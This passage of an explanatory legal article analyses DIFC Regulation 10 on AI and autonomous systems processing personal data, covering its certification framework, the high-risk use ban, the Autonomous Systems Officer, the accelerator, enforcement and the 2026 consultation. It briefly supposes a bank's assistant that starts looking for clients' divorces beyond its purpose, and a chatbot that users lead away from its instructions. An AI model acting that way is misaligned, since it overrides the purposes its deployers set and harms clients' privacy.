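The September text requires firms to list the codes, certifications or principles behind a System's design or development, instead of the codes that the System complies with. The examples now include the AI framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that worked from the NIST framework can say so without proving that its product meets every part of it.

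The evidence provisions make more sense in the September text than in the April draft. The draft required an algorithm to contain a risk assessment. The firm must now provide evidence of the algorithm that makes a System request human intervention, along with a risk and impact assessment. A new provision requires the same for processing that might break the marketing rules in Regulation 9. For discrimination, the firm still has to provide evidence only of "any" such algorithm, so a firm that has none can perhaps still say so, but it would have to provide the assessment anyway.

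The register has grown considerably. It must now also cover:

- the necessity and proportionality of the processing
- whether the System will only make automated decisions
- the lawful bases for processing data with third parties or authorities
- the contractual obligations of joint controllers, processors and sub-processors
- the safeguards for sending data abroad

A firm may redact or summarise its evidence, but only as far as necessary to protect intellectual property or comply with other laws. The Commissioner can demand the full version and order changes to the redactions. This seems a fair compromise, since a developer is more likely to hand over a sensitive document if its competitors cannot read it. However, the permission covers evidence about certification and human intervention but not the register, which looks like an oversight. If a competitor counted as a "relevant party", a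 term that is still undefined, it could ask to see the obligations of a firm's processors, and the firm would have no express right to redact them.

The standard on bias became more realistic. The phrase "should be unbiased and mitigated" is clumsy, but it presumably means that firms should reduce any bias they cannot remove. The fairness concept now also includes mitigating bias "where possible". However, under the opening words of Regulation 10.3.1, a System still "must" follow the concepts.

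### Limits on what a System may decide for itself

Regulation 10.3.2 is stricter in the final text than in the draft. The April version required only that Systems meet any audit and certification requirements the Commissioner might set. The final version keeps this requirement and adds compliance with the design concepts. It also prohibits any System that can process personal data for a purpose people have not defined or approved, unless the System defined that purpose solely on the basis of human-defined principles and within human-defined constraints.

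The test is what the System "is capable of", whether or not it has done it. If the bank's only instruction was to keep clients satisfied, and this left the assistant able to start looking for divorces, the bank arguably broke the rule when it switched the assistant on. On a strict reading, a firm would also be in breach if a user could get its chatbot to depart from its instructions. Few language models could pass such a test, so a regulator would probably have to accept effective controls instead.

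The prohibition also covers people who only receive the benefit of a System or its output. The insurer could therefore break the rule by relying on a report from a tool that lacked proper limits, even though it had no way to check the tool's limits.

### Why high-risk use was banned at first

Regulation 10.3.3 had no counterpart in the draft. It concerns sub-clause (a) of the Law's definition of High Risk Processing Activities, which covers new or different technology that increases the risk to people or makes their rights harder to exercise. Nobody may use, operate or commercially offer a System for such processing unless:

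1. the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for Systems used in High Risk Processing Activities
2. the System complies with all of them
3. the System processes personal data solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes
4. the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO)

No firm can satisfy the first condition on its own. Under Regulation 10.3.2, a System must meet whatever certification requirements the Commissioner "may" set, so if there are none, the firm can go ahead. Under Regulation 10.3.3, the requirements must already exist. There were none on 1 September 2023, so the provision worked as a ban. The drafters intended this, and wrote in a note that no System could be used for high-risk processing until the Commissioner had issued the requirements. The note refers to all high-risk processing, although the regulation covers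 only sub-clause (a).

While the ban lasted, a firm that warned clients it could not erase their data was almost admitting that its new AI tool was unlawful.

For about a year, no firm could meet the first condition. The DIFC's 2024 award entry described an advisory committee's work on a certification process and on a "job description" for the ASO. The Commissioner published a certification framework in September 2024, according to Waystone's *September 2024 WCS Middle East RegulatUpdate* (2024).

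The third condition is stricter than the general rule, because a System in high-risk use is not allowed to define its own purposes, even within limits. It could perhaps suggest a purpose for a person to approve, though the text does not specify what approval involves.

The ASO must have the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and tasks as a data protection officer. The text does not specify whether one person can hold both posts. The Deployer "or" the Operator must appoint the ASO, so an officer at the vendor might meet the bank's obligation too.

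### Complaints and misleading claims

Regulation 10.3.5 lets data subjects challenge the outcome of a System's processing by submitting a complaint. The new provision may add little, because people could already complain about a breach of the Law and the procedure is the same. But it would let a bank's client, for example, challenge an unfair result without first knowing which duty the bank broke. It also brings the DIFC closer to the British principle of contestability and redress, which was missing from the April draft, though there is no evidence that the British principle prompted the change.

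Regulation 6.2, also new, allows the Commissioner to investigate and act on complaints that a controller or processor has behaved unfairly or deceptively. It refers specifically to Regulation 10, and its examples include misleading privacy notices and misleading public claims about certifications or adherence to codes. This balances the softer wording on codes, which lets a firm say that its developers worked from the NIST framework without proving full compliance. If they did not work from it, the firm can face enforcement. Neither this power nor the high-risk ban was in the consultation draft, so nobody had the chance to comment on them.

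### Found data and marketing consent

Under the final Regulation 8.4, a person who finds someone else's data is neither its controller nor its processor, which answers Question 1 in the DIFC Authority's consultation paper. The finder is a "temporary custodian", who must try to trace the previous holder and give them thirty days to collect the material. If that fails, the finder hands it to the Commissioner, who decides whether it contains personal data and whether a breach occurred. The landlord no longer has to make that assessment and can seek to recover its costs from the former tenant. Penalties now apply only where "necessary and proportionate", wording similar to that of Questions 4 and 5. Comments from landlords may explain these changes, but there is no direct evidence of this.

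The main change to marketing consent is that a company relying on earlier contact or consent must now take proportionate steps to assess whether the consent is still valid. If the person would no longer reasonably expect the processing to continue, the company must contact them again without delay.

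## Enactment in September 2023 and the completion of the rules since

The amended Regulations took effect on 1 September 2023, and the DIFC announced them on 7 September. Some law firms give 7 September as the date of enactment, but Clyde & Co describes it only as the date of the announcement, and the DIFC gave 1 September in its 2024 award entry. The April draft had not contained the ban on high-risk use, so unless the DIFC warned firms privately, they learned of the ban after it had taken effect.

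### What the DIFC claimed and promised

In its announcement, the DIFC called Regulation 10 the first enacted regulation in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia on processing personal data through AI and other autonomous systems. Lawyers made narrower claims. Clyde & Co called the Regulations one of the first AI laws in the Middle East, and Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) calls Regulation 10 the first in the Gulf to impose specific duties on controllers and processors that use such systems. In the award entry, the DIFC described the rule as the first of its kind anywhere. This is hard to accept, because in July 2023 China had published its final measures on generative AI, which also deal with personal information.

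The DIFC also promoted the rule as a "plug and play" space for other bodies' principles. A developer can choose the framework that best fits its product, such as the OECD's or NIST's, and the DIFC does not impose one of its own. The award entry adds that the choice must be "within reason" and that the Commissioner can ask to be consulted. This flexibility is convenient for a multinational that already follows a framework elsewhere. It also makes certification harder, since an auditor needs a common standard and two banks may have built their systems on different frameworks.

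The DIFC promised guidance "in due course", and by June 2024 its website had guidance and answers to common questions on Regulation 10. The DIFC expected to test use cases through further consultation, inspection or supervision. It was also considering a sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers, users, regulators and other organisations would try out systems together.

In an early legal assessment on 28 September 2023, Clyde & Co advised technology providers, including the zone's many fintech companies, to build the requirements into their products, and warned that breaches could lead to fines under the Law. For companies that only sell a System, the advice was mainly commercial, because their customers would ask for the evidence.

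### The advisory committee

The DIFC had set up its advisory committee by June 2024 to recommend improvements to the regulation and its guidance. The members included the three privacy organisations already mentioned and other data protection authorities from the Global Privacy Assembly. The DIFC named no individuals in its entry.

The committee was also developing a governance framework. Its work on certification and the ASO would fill the gaps that kept high-risk use unlawful, but the ASO's duties were still at an early stage of development. The DIFC was still asking the public what the officer should do when Waystone wrote its guide, apparently in 2025. The award entry uses both "Autonomous Systems Officer" and "Automated Systems Officer" for the post.

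The DIFC wrote that the committee would "set a high bar for accountability of the Commissioner". But the committee only makes recommendations, and nothing in the entry suggests that the Commissioner has to follow them.

### How certification works

Under the certification framework, which Waystone's newsletter reported in September 2024, the DIFC accredits certification bodies, and those bodies certify Systems. The Commissioner's office therefore does not have to inspect every product itself, which would be difficult for a small regulator.

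GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, a machine-written summary of the framework, gives the conditions for each level. A certification body must show independence and expertise and have transparent procedures for complaints and disputes. Systems must meet the framework's audit criteria, and the firms behind them must follow the principles in the Systems Certification Program Requirements. Waystone adds that firms need an internal governance framework for their AI systems and other organisational and technical measures.

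A certificate covers one System, not the whole firm, according to *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a page for the compliance-software company Vanta. A bank with a certified client assistant would need a second certificate for a high-risk recruitment tool, even if the same team ran both.

Malik identifies one accredited certification body, Middle East Privacy, which is Vanta's business partner and also supplies outsourced ASOs. If it supplied a client's ASO and then certified that client's System, it would be judging its own staff's governance work, which would be hard to reconcile with the independence requirement. Malik does not suggest that it does both for the same client, and the framework may well forbid this.

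Vendors also describe the certification duty more broadly than the text does, and those that sell help with certification have an interest in doing so. Malik treats all four kinds of high-risk processing in the Law as potential triggers and gives credit scoring and employee monitoring as examples. Regulation 10.3.3 covers only the first kind, which must involve a new or different technology. A bank that has scored loan applications with the same model for ten years probably does not need a certificate under the regulation, though it might under the broader guidance note.

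### When high-risk use became lawful

The sources disagree about when certification requirements first existed. Baker McKenzie and Waystone both say that the DIFC published its framework in 2024. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (19 January 2026) describes both the general and the high-risk requirements as expected during 2026.

The 2024 date is better supported. Mayer Brown does not mention the framework, and its account closely follows the 2023 guidance notes, which were written when the requirements were still to come. Mayer Brown's account may still be right in a narrower sense if the DIFC intended to issue more detailed requirements later.

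Publication of the framework met only the first of the four conditions for high-risk use. A System also had to comply with the requirements, for which a firm seems to need a certificate from an accredited body. These bodies did not yet exist when Waystone wrote its guide, which advised firms to prepare for certification once they did. By June 2026, the DIFC listed approved certification bodies on its website, according to The Executive Brief's *DIFC starts 30-day AI data rules consultation, with new Regulation 11 underway* (2026).

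The ban therefore probably lasted in practice until some time between 2025 and mid-2026, well after the framework appeared. It then ended only for Systems that obtained a certificate, and no public record of a certified System has been found. The Executive Brief counts more than 1,670 technology and innovation firms in the zone. Very likely at least one of them, or one of the banks, adopted a risky new AI tool in those years. Some probably broke the rule, or decided that their tools did not meet the definition of high risk.

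### The accelerator

The DIFC had told the award's judges that it planned an "accelerator" to review the privacy protections built into a system. The accelerator became the sandbox that the DIFC had considered in 2023. DIFC Innovation Hub's *Reg 10 Accelerator Workshop* describes an event, held no later than July 2025, at which developers and users of AI were to start testing the accelerator. Ninety-nine people attended. The programme included a case study and sessions on certification, the ASO and the regulator's enforcement plans.

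According to GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10 Accelerator Framework*, another machine-written summary, a firm applies by answering some initial questions. It then supplies a design document and demonstration materials, such as a trial version of the product, and signs a mutual non-disclosure agreement if asked. Companies outside the DIFC can apply too. The test can stand alone or be added to an existing sandbox, so a fintech company already testing a product under another regulator's supervision would not have to start again.

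The Innovation Hub advertised the accelerator as "worry free" compliance testing, but neither it nor GCC LexAI mentions any immunity if a test reveals a breach. The advisory committee that runs the accelerator also advises the Commissioner, who enforces the rule. A non-disclosure agreement would protect trade secrets from competitors, but it would not necessarily stop the Commissioner from acting on what the testers found.

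The accelerator does not replace certification either. The bank could use it to find out whether its assistant can start looking for clients who are getting divorced and, if so, fix the problem before paying for an audit.

### Enforcement

Waystone reported that the DIFC planned to start enforcing Regulation 10 in early 2026. Malik writes that full enforcement began in January 2026, and Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) gives the date as 1 January. Both Vanta and Noqta sell compliance help, and neither cites an official notice of the date, but their accounts fit the plan Waystone described.

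Regulation 10 has bound firms since September 2023, so Noqta's description of 1 January 2026 as a "compliance deadline" at the end of a transition period is misleading. The regulation applied even while the regulator held back from enforcing it, and throughout that time a client could have complained to the Commissioner or asked the Courts for compensation.

No enforcement action under Regulation 10 has come to light. Baker McKenzie recorded no enforcement activity on AI or automated decisions as of 23 December 2024. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement*, in a version from November 2025, lists the Commissioner's work in more detail:

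| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | – | – | 331 | – |
| Decision notices after investigations | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preliminary notices of administrative fines | – | 150 | 200 | – |
| Decision notices imposing administrative fines | – | 173 | 64 | – |

(A dash means that the page gives no figure.)

The DIFC does not link any of these cases to Regulation 10. It says the administrative fines were for basic failures, such as not renewing a registration or not answering an investigator. The figures stop before January 2026, so they cannot show whether the Commissioner has become more active since then.

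The Commissioner's office inspects firms through an automated process on the DIFC's client portal, which reaches at least 100 firms a year. This process could easily establish whether a bank has a register of its AI systems or has appointed an ASO, but it could hardly establish whether the bank's assistant stays within its limits, because someone would have to test the assistant. Breaches of the most novel parts of Regulation 10 are therefore more likely to emerge from a complaint or a certification audit.

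### The 2026 consultation

On 18 June 2026 the DIFC Authority opened Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, its first proposed revision of Regulation 10. The Authority again allowed thirty days for comments, until 18 July. Gulf News (2026) quotes Visser, as Chief Legal Officer, saying that the rules had to remain "practical, clear and able to respond" to the way people use the technology. Visser, whom the DIFC's website still named as Commissioner in February, again collected the comments.

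The proposals address several difficulties that the 2023 text created. One is that a firm's notice to users must list the codes or principles behind its System, but a new kind of product may have none. Hadef & Partners (2026) explains that the firm would instead have to describe the measures it had taken to build data protection into the design. The Commissioner and any relevant advisory body could then ask for an impact assessment, or convene a group of reviewers to recommend technical and governance changes.

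In the same part of the regulation, "policy frameworks" would replace "principles", which would let firms cite a wider range of governance documents. The change extends the "plug and play" idea of 2023.

Safety would become a sixth design concept. Systems would need safeguards to identify how they use data, assess the risk of harm, including physical harm, and reduce discriminatory or biased outcomes. The last safeguard overlaps heavily with the existing concepts of fairness and ethics. The new element is physical harm, and the drafters would also add the word "physical" to the concept of security. Because a System must comply with the design concepts before anyone may lawfully use it, a firm running an unsafe System would be in breach even if nobody had been hurt.

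The drafters evidently had robots and other devices in mind. A new guidance note would require a device to make its notice available through an ordinary means of interaction, such as a voice assistant. If the bank put a talking robot in its lobby, a visitor should be able to hear the notice from the robot instead of looking for it on a website. The 2023 text was written on the assumption that the notice would appear in an application or on a website.

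The ASO would need regulatory, technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a data protection officer. Malik tells firms that one person can hold both posts, but Hadef & Partners warns them not to assume that their current data protection officer is qualified for the role. A small fund manager whose data protection officer is a lawyer might have to hire someone else or buy in the service. Firms that do not need an ASO would still have to make somebody responsible for complying with these rules.

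A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise accreditation and certification frameworks. Hadef & Partners expects this to allow the DIFC to accept some foreign certificates as equivalent to its own, which would spare international firms a second audit. But equivalence may be hard to establish because ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's management system, whereas the DIFC certifies each System. An ISO certificate could show that the bank has sound procedures, but not that its assistant keeps to its purposes. The Commissioner might accept it for part of an assessment and still require a test of the product.

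The DIFC's announcement, carried in Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of Amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), presents the amendments as a refinement for an "AI native jurisdiction". Hadef & Partners also sees no substantial restructuring. But almost three years after the DIFC had made high-risk use depend on certification and the ASO, it was still promising greater clarity on both.

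The 2026 amendments do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Noqta reported on 9 August that they were moving towards enactment, and there is no known later announcement. In 2023 the DIFC took about three and a half months from the close of comments to the start of the new rules. At that pace, the 2026 amendments would have taken effect at the beginning of November. The DIFC may have been slow to publicise them, as it announced the 2023 rules six days late, but several weeks without an announcement suggest that the 2023 text still applies.
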